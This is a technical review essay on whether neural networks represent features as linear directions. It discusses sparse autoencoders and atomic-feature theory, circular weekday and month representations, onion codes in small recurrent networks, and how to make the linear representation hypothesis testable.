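*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* develops the one-direction claim into a testable theory. The theory assumes that a model's vector for a text is a sum of the directions of M "atomic" features, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength. At most K of these strengths are above zero for any text. The directions must also be different enough that no two combinations of up to K features produce the same vector.

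#### When the decomposition is unique

The first theorem gives conditions under which there is only one efficient way to break the vectors into directions. It requires every set of K atoms to occur together in some texts, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them for some texts, and one that has M directions and uses K at a time must consist of the same atoms.

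The paper illustrates this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better once all the combinations occur.

The conditions rule out describing a circle as a sine and a cosine. Since strengths cannot be negative, the cosine would need one atom for its positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, for its negative values. These two atoms could never be active together, which violates richness, and they would sum to zero, which violates the condition on the directions. The theorem therefore fits months as separate presence features better than it fits value codes. It also assumes that atoms exist, so it cannot show that a given model has them.

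#### Three predictions

The evidence for atoms comes from a second theorem, the recovery principle, which concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too small to hold every atom. Suppose an SAE has m dictionary vectors, allows K of them to be active at once, and comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible error. It then approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms ranked below the m-th. The theorem also assumes that the atoms sometimes occur apart from one another and that their strengths are well spread out.

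This guarantee covers only a small part of the dictionary. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the atoms beyond the m-th have a combined frequency of roughly 1/m, so the theorem guarantees recovery of only about √m atoms. For m = 10,000, that is about 100, ignoring constants. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share.

The theory leads to three predictions, which the researchers tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 dictionary vectors:

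- **Size:** many vectors in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. About 70% of the vectors in SAEs of size 4,096 did (72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other).
- **Data:** SAEs trained on different texts should share vectors for the features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of vectors matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
- **Hierarchy:** large enough SAEs should recover both broad features and their narrower subtypes. For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery was highest at the two largest sizes.

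The third prediction conflicts with the common observation that broad features "split" and disappear as SAEs grow. Suppose that a model represents a cat as pet + cat and a dog as pet + dog. An SAE with one vector for these animals learns a mixture that is active for both. With two vectors, it learns one for each animal, and neither represents "pet" alone. With three, it can learn all three atoms. The researchers found this pattern for words beginning with "a", but it disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more vectors at once.

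All these tests used two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The researchers say a next step is to study the activation vectors inside language models, where others found the calendar circles.

The researchers counted two vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 46°. If an SAE spreads four or more vectors evenly around a circle in a plane, every point on the circle is within 45° of one of them. Such vectors would therefore match across SAEs even if the circle had no special directions.

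The researchers also matched vectors by when they were active, and about 60% to 66% of those in the size-4,096 SAEs persisted. This is harder to explain if the vectors divide curves arbitrarily. If a larger SAE cut each stretch of a curve into four, for example, the on–off patterns of the old and new vectors would correlate at only about 0.5, below the required 0.7. But these figures cover all dictionary vectors, so they could be high even if the few on curves were unstable.

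#### Curves from feature strengths

An appendix to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* applies the theory to curves. If the atoms hold all the information in a vector, their strengths alone should reproduce any curve found in the vectors. The researchers embedded all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" with gemini-embedding-2 and picked twelve month-related features from the largest SAE. Principal component analysis of the twelve strengths alone recovered the curve. The same method recovered the curve for 374 strong, bright colors from eight color features. Because this method ignores the features' directions, overlap between them cannot be the source of the curves.

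The result shows that single-direction features can be enough to reconstruct a curve. The researchers chose the features and filtered the colors after exploring the data, so we can't conclude that such reconstructions are typical.

It also does not show that the features are separate units in the model. If each feature responded only to its own month, and with equal strength, all months would be equally far apart and no calendar order would appear. The strengths can trace a curve only if at least some features also respond to neighboring months. Bhalla and colleagues describe similar graded responses in SAEs trained on a language model, and interpret them as the SAE "tiling" a single curve with local detectors.

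SAEs can produce such tiles even when there is only one feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 vectors divided the circle into progressively smaller arcs, and the training loss kept falling until there were dozens of vectors. Finding many directions is therefore weak evidence that the model has many features.

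Tiling could also leave too few vectors for other features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million vectors found only 3 million features because it used so many vectors on a single common curve. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra vectors early on. The weekday and month representations also vary in radius, depending on intensity, so tiling may be less of a problem in practice, though Michaud and colleagues left that question open.

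### Telling many directions from one feature

#### Features that occur together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes comparing a representation's shape with how often the features occur together. If the shape matches these correlations, it may come from presence features that share space. If the shape appears without such correlations, as in modular addition, the network has probably learned value codes for the task.

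Months are correlated in ordinary text, so this comparison cannot rule out a value code. It can also mislead if it covers only the months themselves. Karkada and colleagues found that months still form a circle in word vectors after the statistics for every pair of months are deleted. The deletion changes only 144 entries in a 25,000-by-25,000 table, while the time of year affects the use of many other words. The twelve months could therefore be separate features in the network, and their arrangement could still come from a single variable in the world.

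Bhalla and colleagues use a related test on SAEs. Dictionary vectors should be active together everywhere on a curve if a small group of them spans the subspace containing it, but should not be active together if each covers a different stretch. The SAEs they trained on Llama-3.1-8B showed a pattern between these two. The test shows how a particular SAE divides up a curve, and a different SAE could divide the same curve differently.

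#### Points between the values

Olah's continuity criterion favors a multidimensional feature if the points between its values have their own meanings. By this criterion, the weekday results of Gupta and colleagues favor seven separate features, because clock time lies mostly outside the weekday plane and small changes have more effect at points between the days than at the days themselves.

The difference in sensitivity could be a side effect of having seven separate weekday words to predict. To check, Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output and measured the changes in the remaining probabilities. The pattern weakened but did not disappear.

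The criterion supports separate features less strongly when the variable is continuous. A defender of the one-direction claim can list seven days, but would need to say how many features make up a range of colors or temperatures, and where each one ends.

#### Edits along the circle

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared two paths between days of the week in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The first followed a smooth curve fitted through the average activation vectors for the seven days. As they moved the model's vector along this curve in small steps from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. The second path was a straight line. Along it, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated words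 sometimes became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering should follow the curve. Their result fits both descriptions, because seven separate directions arranged in a circle would produce the same order. The fitted curve passes through the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, while the straight path passes close to the center, where no day is strongly represented. The smooth transitions also depend on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues edited layer 2 on the same kind of prompt, the output changed in steps, shifting little near each day and quickly between days.

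Combining two values would be a better test. On a perfect circle, January and July point in opposite directions, so their vectors add to zero, the same as when no month is present. If the months are separate features, the network should be able to tell a text that mentions both from one that mentions neither. The Wikipedia autoencoder can mostly do this, because its month vectors also differ outside the plane of the circle.

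In the closest experiment on a language model, Gupta and colleagues left it uncertain which of two days a flight was on. Adding half of each day's vector would have put the result midway between the two days, and a continuous scale of days could have put it there too. Instead, the vectors moved inward along one day's spoke. This supports neither account of uncertainty, but it does support treating the spokes as special directions.

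#### Rays and special directions

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah explained how both descriptions can be correct, using the rays that the scaling condition requires. We can treat each ray as a one-dimensional feature "locked on" to one value, so a multidimensional feature is something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features.

In this picture, no ray has a special role in the network. A true circle has a ray at 10° and another at 11°, and there is no reason to count one as a feature and not the other. Olah left open whether some manifolds have a set of directions that describes them especially naturally. The seven spokes in Llama-3.1-8B could be such a set. If SAEs trained from different random starting points kept finding the same directions on a circle, that would also suggest those directions are special. Bhalla and colleagues argue that arbitrary tilings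 should vary from run to run.

Many tests cannot separate the descriptions because both assign the same vector to each input. A probe for Tuesday has the same weights either way, and steering toward Tuesday adds the same vector. Removing the whole weekday plane removes seven directions or one circular feature, with the same effect on the model's answers. Even a point between the days fits both. With the days evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday is equal to

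0.555 × Monday + 0.555 × Tuesday,

so one can call it an intermediate value of one feature or two features that are both partly active. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes the character count in both ways, as a family of features that each cover a range of counts and as a single curve. The descriptions make different predictions only if one also says which rays are features, how many can be active at once, and what a combination of two of them means.

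## Testing addition and scaling on sequences stored by magnitude

The scaling condition requires a shorter vector to stand for the same value with less confidence, as it does in the weekday representations. A code in which a shorter vector stands for a different value would violate this. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe such a code in small networks trained to repeat a list of tokens. They named it an onion representation because reading it requires peeling off one layer to reach the next.

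### Repeating a list of tokens

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a recurrent design that predates the transformer. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores information about the tokens it has read in a single vector, called its state. Once the list ends, the network no longer has access to it, so the state has to hold every token and its position.

Each list had one to nine tokens, chosen at random from an alphabet of 30, with repeats allowed. After a marker, the network had to reproduce the list in the same order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The researchers trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million lists and tested them on 5,000 others. The smallest networks reproduced 95% of the test lists without error, those with 64 numbers reproduced 97%, and the larger ones made almost no mistakes.

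A GRU controls its memory with gates. Each entry of the state, called a channel, has a gate z between 0 and 1 that mixes old content with new:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate

The network computes the candidate from the current token and the old state. A gate near 1 overwrites the channel, and a gate near 0 leaves it unchanged.

In networks of size 1,024, the gates of different channels closed sharply at different points in the list. A channel whose gate closes after the third token keeps its content from then on, so each position gets its own channels. In networks of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and at the same time.

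Closing the gates gradually gives each token a different weight. Suppose the candidate is the current token's vector, and the gates are at 0.57, 0.22 and 0.10 for three successive tokens. The network writes the first token with weight 0.57, and the next two steps shrink it to 0.57 × 0.78 × 0.90 ≈ 0.4. The second token ends at 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 0.2 and the third at 0.1. All three tokens are in the same channels, each with about half the weight of the one before.

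### Three ways to replace a token

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own linear subspace, and tested this with an intervention. Without changing the network, they trained a rotation of its state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. To replace the second token, for example, they copied the coordinates for position two from the state of another list. If the positions have separate subspaces, the network should then repeat the original list with only that token changed.

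The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighboring tokens. A network that receives its own output as input could use these pairs by matching the token it just produced to the first member of a pair and outputting the second.

The third intervention assumed an onion. The researchers learned a vector E for each token, and a scale s for each position j and channel:

s<sub>j</sub> = gγ<sup>j</sup> + βj + b

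edited state = state + s<sub>j</sub> × (E(new token) − E(old token))

The numbers g, γ, β and b are also learned. The main term, gγ<sup>j</sup>, shrinks by a constant factor from one position to the next if γ is below 1. The table gives the share of lists that each network repeated correctly, first without an edit and then with the intended replacement.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
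|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspaces for pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At sizes 48 and 64, only the onion intervention worked. As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, so training could no longer fit how the scale changes with position. The intervention then succeeded only 21% of the time.

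The onion intervention also worked at size 1,024, where the positions have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the large networks' gates also start open and close in order. The intervention fits a separate decay rate to each channel, so it can imitate channels that close one after another.

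The case for an onion therefore depends on the linear interventions failing in small networks, but they could fail simply because the search for subspaces was too weak. To check this, the researchers trained other GRUs that did not see their own output while repeating the list. At size 64, the intervention on pairs succeeded in 95% of cases in these networks and the onion intervention in only 41%, so the search can find linear subspaces in a state of 64 numbers when they exist. The check is less useful at size 48, where no intervention worked well and the network without feedback was also worse at the task.

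### Reading the list one layer at a time

A network that receives its own output as input can decode an onion by repeating two steps. It outputs the token with the largest weight, then subtracts that token scaled by the current position's weight. The next token then has the largest weight.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that works this way, with each weight 0.4 times the previous one. A factor below 0.5 ensures that all later tokens together weigh less than the current one, even if the later tokens are all the same. If the first weight is 1, for example, the rest add up to less than 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67. The researchers fixed the weights by hand and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

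They then trained several probes to recover lists from the states of the size-64 GRUs. The table compares networks trained with and without feedback from their own output.

| Probe | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary non-linear network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU that does not see its own output | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU that sees its own output | 0.98 | 1.00 |
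| Onion probe, which subtracts each token it reads | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Two of the probes recovered nearly every list from the networks trained with feedback, so the information was present. But the linear probe and the ordinary non-linear probe, which try to read all positions at once, almost always failed. These scores appear to count only lists recovered without error, so the linear probe might still have read the first token.

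### A worked example with two tokens

A smaller case shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose there are only two tokens, a and b, and every list has three positions with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The list aba gives the state

1 × a + 0.5 × b + 0.25 × a = 1.25a + 0.5b.

The weights on a and b always add up to 1.75, so the weight on a determines the whole state. It also identifies the list, because each of the eight lists has a different weight:

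| List | Weight on a | Is position one a? | Is position two a? | Is position three a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbb | 0 | no | no | no |
| bba | 0.25 | no | no | yes |
| bab | 0.5 | no | yes | no |
| baa | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
| abb | 1 | yes | no | no |
| aba | 1.25 | yes | no | yes |
| aab | 1.5 | yes | yes | no |
| aaa | 1.75 | yes | yes | yes |

All eight states lie on one straight line, so any linear probe amounts to a threshold on the weight. A threshold between 0.75 and 1 classifies position one perfectly. Position two is *a* for weights of 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 1.75, but not for 0, 0.25, 1 and 1.25. These two groups alternate along the line, so no threshold separates them. The best one classifies six of the eight lists correctly, which could be mistaken for partial success in a probing experiment.

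The problem can be solved by subtracting 1 from the weight on a if position one is a. The remaining weight is then 0 or 0.25 if position two is b, and 0.5 or 0.75 if it is a, so a single threshold can read position two. After another subtraction, a single threshold can read position three as well.

A non-linear probe could read position two directly with three thresholds. Position three would need seven, and the number roughly doubles with each further position, reaching 511 for position nine. Peeling needs only one threshold per step. The growing number of thresholds may be why the ordinary non-linear probe did so poorly on lists of up to nine tokens, although this example is far simpler than a trained GRU.

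The weight on a is a binary number whose digits give the list in order, with 1 for a and 0 for b. For example, the list aab is 1.10 in binary, or 1.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* constructed a similar code by packing two quantities into the digits of one number, but doubted that networks would use such codes widely because they would be hard to learn through training. However, the small GRUs learned an onion through ordinary training.

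### Which claims an onion violates

If the feature is the token at a given position, the one-direction claim fails for position two, because no direction separates the feature's values there. One could restore linearity by redefining the feature as the total weight on *a*, but one would then have to decide which redefinitions are legitimate.

The onion still satisfies the plain subspace claim, because the token at position two contributes either 0.5a or 0.5b, and both lie in the plane spanned by a and b. But the contributions of the tokens at positions one and three lie in the same plane. An onion therefore violates the stricter hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, in which different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Whether a real GRU's onion satisfies a subspace claim also depends on how many dimensions the claim allows, since the vectors for 30 tokens can span as many as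 30 dimensions, nearly half of a state of size 64.

Addition, one of Olah's two conditions for the additive claim, mostly holds. The state in the example is exactly a sum of token vectors. The onion intervention is evidence that this is roughly true of the trained networks. It adds the same vector for a given replacement whatever the other tokens are, and it succeeded in 83% to 87% of cases at the two smallest sizes. The failures could come from interactions between tokens or from an imperfect fit.

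Scaling fails because doubling 0.5a, the vector for an a at position two, gives the vector for an a at position one. Under the additive claim, doubling should give the same feature at a higher intensity.

Scaling a whole state also changes the list it stores, rather than making the same list more intense. The state for bab is 0.5a + 1.25b, and peeling recovers b, a and b from it. Doubling the state gives a + 2.5b. The first output is still b, but subtracting b at its usual weight of 1 leaves a + 1.5b, so the second output is b instead of a.

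Csordás and colleagues did not run this exact test on their GRUs. Their evidence that scale encodes position comes from the fitted weights and from the control in which they prevented the weights from fitting. A more direct test of the scaling condition would be to multiply one token's contribution by the ratio of two positions' scales and check whether the token moves.

### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

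The example separates the two hypotheses that Garg and colleagues call linear representation and linear accessibility. If each feature is a yes-or-no statement about one position, such as "position one is a" or "position two is b", the state is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by 0 or 1, so it meets their definition of linear representation. The definition allows different features to have vectors that point the same way, as a, 0.5a and 0.25a do. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, each feature has its own direction.

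Linear accessibility fails because changing position one from b to a shifts the state's dot product with any vector by twice as much as the same change at position two. A probe that responds to position two therefore responds more strongly to position one. Adding dimensions does not help as long as the vectors for different positions remain parallel.

In the onion example, the tokens linearly explain all the variation in the state, but a linear probe cannot recover them. Kutluozen and colleagues found the reverse in random networks, where a linear probe succeeded although the variables linearly explained little of the variation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also distinguishes between concepts that a network encodes linearly and concepts that a linear transformation can recover.

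#### What the bounds on dimension explain

Garg and colleagues prove bounds concerning a different obstacle, crowding. Up to constant factors, a linear readout of m features with at most k active at once needs at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and k² log m is enough. For a non-linear readout, the figure is k log(m/k).

The lower bound holds because interference between features adds up. With too few dimensions, some probe must pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so activating those features together produces an error larger than ε. The same bound applies to yes-or-no features read with a threshold, as in the repeat task.

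With nine positions and 30 tokens, k is 9 and m is 270. Ignoring constant factors and using natural logarithms, the non-linear figure is about 31 dimensions and the linear lower bound is about 125. The networks of size 48 and 64 fall between these numbers. They may use onions because they have no room for a linear code, but these estimates don't establish that.

The results for networks without feedback count against this explanation. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 89% of the lists from those networks. The lower bound does not rule out this result because it assumes that every combination of k features must be readable, including combinations that never occur, such as two tokens in one position.

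Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead derives how many dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work on most inputs. For random feature directions, this number grows as k log m, much more slowly than k², but the constants are large. Under Vompa's noise-free formula, about 670 dimensions guarantee a 95% chance that every reading in the repeat task is within 0.5 of its correct value. Training can find better directions than random ones, and the correct token only has to score highest of the 30 at each position. So neither set of bounds predicts the size at which a GRU should switch to an onion representation.

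Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion needs only 30 distinguishable directions, while a code with a direction for every token at every position needs hundreds. This favors onions in small networks, but a network needs feedback to read one. At size 64, networks learned onions with feedback and linear codes without it.

#### Token vectors that are not quite parallel

In the trained GRUs, the fitted scales differ by channel, so the vectors for one token at different positions are not exactly parallel. Suppose the weights for three positions are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in one channel and 1, 0.4 and 0.16 in another. If the vector for a is (1, 1), its versions at the three positions are

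(1, 1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.16).

Their dot products with the probe vector (10, −10) are 0, 1 and 0.9. This probe does not respond to an a at position one, but it barely distinguishes position two from position three. A third channel with a different decay rate could help separate those two. The large weights also amplify noise, so an error of 0.05 in one channel shifts the reading by 0.5.

Garg and colleagues prove that features can have nearly parallel vectors and still be linearly readable, if the probes use the small differences between them. They also show that this cannot happen when the feature vectors and probe vectors all have lengths close to one. A GRU's state may therefore still be linearly readable when its token vectors are nearly parallel. The stronger evidence against linear readability is that the linear probe recovered only 1% of the lists.

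The channel scales also connect the small networks to the large ones. A plain sum of two vectors x and y does not record which came first. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss a remedy in which each position has its own matrix:

r = Ax + By

If A and B are random rotations, the vectors for a feature in the two positions are nearly perpendicular, and a linear probe can read both. The formula also describes both kinds of GRU. In an ideal onion, each matrix multiplies every channel by the same number, so a feature's vectors in different positions stay parallel. In the large networks, each matrix keeps some channels and sets the others to zero, which gives every position its own subspace.

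#### What a sparse autoencoder would find

An SAE could mislead a researcher studying an onion. For the list aba, an SAE with a and b as its dictionary vectors would reconstruct the state perfectly, with strengths of 1.25 and 0.5. The strengths would show which tokens the list contains, but a researcher who read them as intensities would miss the order. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that methods that search for meaningful vectors can overlook how a network relates them in this way.

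SAEs with better encoders would not necessarily solve the problem. Vompa finds that strongly decaying feature strengths, as in language models, favor greedy decoders, which repeatedly find and subtract the most prominent remaining feature. This resembles peeling, but a standard greedy decoder would remove all 1.25 units of a at once. To recover the second a, it would need the information that the first position has a weight of exactly 1.

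### Whether larger models use magnitude this way

Csordás and colleagues found that onions were the only account that worked in networks of size 48 and 64, all of them GRUs trained on one task. They acknowledge that an onion suits recall in forward or reverse order but not general storage, because a network must remove the outer layers to reach an inner one. An onion would be of little use in a model that needs the seventh token of a list before the first.

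Numerical precision also limits the length of the list. In the toy model, the ninth token has a weight of 0.4<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. The GRUs still learned onions easily in this format, perhaps because many channels store redundant copies. The paper does not determine how long a list such a code could hold.

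They had reason to believe that onions could also arise in transformers and state-space models, but did not test this. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have found an onion representation in either. The search has not been exhaustive, and few experiments would have detected one.

#### Normalization layers

Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a standard length, which might seem to rule out codes based on magnitude. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions the suggestion that rescaling makes models more likely to store features as directions, since it doesn't change a vector's direction.

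Rescaling would erase a code that uses only the total length of the vector. If a model represented one, two or three copies of a as a, 1.5a and 1.75a, all three would become the same vector. But an onion with several tokens depends on their relative weights, which rescaling preserves. If a and b are perpendicular and of length one, 1.25a + 0.5b becomes 0.93a + 0.37b, and the ratio between the weights is still 2.5. Vompa notes more generally that such rescaling changes a feature's signal and the interference from other features by the same factor.

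The probe that Csordás and colleagues designed for onions also uses normalization. At each step, it normalizes a copy of the state to identify the largest token, then subtracts that token from the original state. Similarly, each layer in many transformers reads a normalized copy of a running vector and adds its output to the original. Normalization therefore rules out some magnitude codes, but not onions.

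Magnitude affects what transformers compute. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes to a vector's direction with equally large changes to its magnitude, and reports that they impair different abilities. Repairing the outputs of the normalization layers undid 29.9% of the damage from changes in magnitude and 13.7% of the damage from changes in direction. These effects could arise because magnitude encodes a feature's intensity, so they are not evidence that it encodes position.

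#### Models with a fixed memory

Transformers need onion representations less than GRUs do, because attention gives them direct access to each earlier token. State-space models and linear-attention models are closer to GRUs, since they compress the text so far into a fixed-size state. If such a model copies a passage in order and receives each copied token as input, it meets the conditions that favored onion representations in the GRUs.

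Researchers have studied copying in these models mainly by measuring capacity. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports that, with a suitable starting point for training, the copying capacity of Mamba, a state-space model, grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. One would expect this if each token needs its own share of the state, but measuring capacity doesn't show how a model encodes position. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tests copying from passages of natural text after training on passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. A single series of weights that halved at each token would be far too small by the end of such a passage, so an onion representation could at most cover short stretches of it.

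*Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* analyzes recurrent networks that recall a sequence after a delay. Each step multiplies the old state by a fixed matrix W before adding the new input, so an input from three steps ago appears in the state multiplied by W³. If W only shrinks vectors, the result is an onion with the newest token outermost. If W rotates them, inputs of different ages point in different directions, and a linear probe may be able to tell them apart. Applying the interventions of Csordás and colleagues to a trained state-space model would help show which kind of code it uses, if the linear interventions are tested too.

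### Directions among centroids

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) also challenge the usual hypothesis. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, they argue that researchers should look for feature directions among a network's centroids instead of its activation vectors. A centroid summarizes how a part of the network responds to small changes near a given input.

The layer from the simplest example, which turned (1, 3) into (0, 4), illustrates the calculation. It computes 2x − y and x + y and replaces negative results with zero. Near (1, 3), the first output stays at zero, so its sensitivities to x and y are (0, 0), while the second output's are (1, 1). Adding the two pairs gives the centroid (1, 1). Near (3, 1), both outputs are positive, so the centroid is (2, −1) + (1, 1) = (3, 0).

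The motivation is that a later layer can discard a direction in activation space, so the direction may have no effect on the output. Walker and colleagues colored images of clothing so that color correlated with the labels, trained networks to classify the images, and then tried to read the color with linear probes. They report that centroids are less likely than activation vectors to reveal features that the network does not use. They also found that image textures separate along linear directions among the centroids of a standard vision network.

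These results bear on where to look for features and whether the network uses them. They do not add another case like the onion, because Walker and colleagues still represent features as directions and do not identify a feature that violates addition or scaling. Centroids can also hide magnitude. In the layer above, doubling the input from (1, 3) to (2, 6) leaves the centroid at (1, 1), so the centroid would lose any information stored in the length of an activation vector.

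## Fixing in advance what would refute the weak claim

An onion representation violates the scaling condition only if the feature is the token at each position. Someone defending a linear claim can choose a different feature after seeing the result, leave the original one out of the claim, or allow it a larger subspace. Each of these changes is sometimes reasonable, but if there is no limit on them, no experiment can count against the claim.

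### Three ways around a counterexample

#### Leaving the feature out

The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can answer any counterexample with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Smith, whose essay separated the weak and strong claims, later wrote that the evidence for the weak one is that researchers can often find a property that a network represents as a direction. Smith conceded that this description was vague and arguably said less than the essay had. If the weak claim means only that at least one feature is a direction, the "mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello network already establish it, and no later result can refute it.

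Positive results don't establish a general claim either. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of gender, one using word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and the other using sentences about a nurse. The feature has the same name in both, but the inputs differ, so evidence from one may not apply to the other. A result about one model also may not hold for a successor trained on different data.

The claim that some features are directions becomes testable if it specifies in advance which ones. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied relations between a subject and an object in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map from subject to object tended to exist where the two often occur together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their CEOs. Researchers can count co-occurrences before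 they train any probe, so this pattern yields predictions that could fail.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for similar predictors of successful steering. It tests 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using examples that do and do not show each behavior. Steering was more reliable when the differences between activations for the two kinds of example pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Without such measurements, calling a behavior nonlinear would only restate that steering had failed.

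#### Letting the subspace grow

Any m points fit in m − 1 dimensions once one subtracts their average, so a subspace claim without a limit on dimension holds for every feature with finitely many values. Probes have a related problem. The average vectors for the seven days of the week will usually span all six dimensions available to them. A linear probe, w · x + b, can then match any seven numbers exactly, such as a die roll for each day or the number of letters in its name, because it has to satisfy only seven equations and w has thousands of entries.

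#### Renaming the feature

In the onion example with two tokens and three positions, the state becomes linear if one defines the feature as the total weight on token a instead of the token at each position. That weight is a coordinate of the state, so doubling the vector doubles the weight, and the redefined feature also satisfies the scaling condition.

However, the new feature predicts the network's behavior poorly. Raising the weight on a from 0.75 to 1 (and lowering the weight on b to match) changes the list from baa to abb, replacing all three tokens. Raising it by the same amount again, to 1.25, changes abb to aba, replacing only the last token. The renaming is also exact only for an idealized onion. In the trained GRUs, scales differ between channels, so each token would need several such weights.

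Nanda and colleagues also changed the feature when they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". But their new labels led to a further prediction, that adding a "mine" vector would change the color of a disc in the network's internal board, and the experiment confirmed it. The total weight on a only restates a coordinate of the state and adds no prediction about the network's behavior. Every network's states have coordinates, so if this kind of renaming were allowed, every network would count as linear.

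### A claim about one feature

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not well defined, because the answer depends on the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They propose testing one feature at a time. Their two-part definition separates whether a feature is linearly decodable from whether the model uses it.

To test whether a feature is decodable, the researcher fixes:

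- a model M and a location l inside it
- a dataset D
- a function y that gives the feature's correct value for each input x
- a loss ℓ that scores each error, and a tolerance ε for the average loss.

Write emb(x) for the activation vector of input x at that location. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and some vector b satisfy

E<sub>x∼D</sub> [ ℓ( W emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε,

where E means the average over the dataset. (Strictly, D is a distribution of inputs and not a finite list.)

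For example, suppose we test the Othello network with the error rate as the average loss and ε set at 0.05. The best linear probe had an error rate of 0.4% for the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", so that feature passes, but at least 25% for "black", "white" and "empty", so that feature fails. We can report both results without deciding whether the network represents "the board" linearly.

For features that pass, the second part of the definition has the researcher specify an intervention on the activation vector and check whether the output changes as it should for a different value of the feature. This tests the step from the activation vector to the output, whereas a probe tests the step from the input to the activation vector. The two tests can give different results, as in GPT-2, which arranges the days of the week in a circle but cannot do calendar arithmetic.

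### What the definition leaves open

The definition requires the researcher to state these choices but does not restrict them. Suppose the seven days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon in a plane. If the feature is a choice among seven classes, it passes with no errors, because the day can be identified by taking the dot product of its position with each corner's direction and picking the largest. If the feature is the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and the loss is squared error, the best affine function of position in the plane explains only 66% of the variance. The feature then fails if the tolerance for unexplained variance is, say, 10%.

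The same vectors can therefore pass or fail depending on how we describe the feature. Lee and colleagues list circular weekdays as a non-linear representation, but the circle is linear under the seven-class version of their own definition. The definition tests whether a linear readout exists, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that takes one direction from one that takes two or two hundred. It would also count the variables in Kutluozen and colleagues' random networks as linearly represented.

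It also sets no limit on the number of dimensions the probe may use. The figure of 66% assumes that the days differ only within a plane. A probe that can use the whole activation vector could fit the numbers from 0 to 6 exactly, just as it could fit any other seven numbers. The same problem arises when the dataset is small. If D consists of the 49 weekday prompts, an affine map with thousands of weights per output can usually fit any labels for them.

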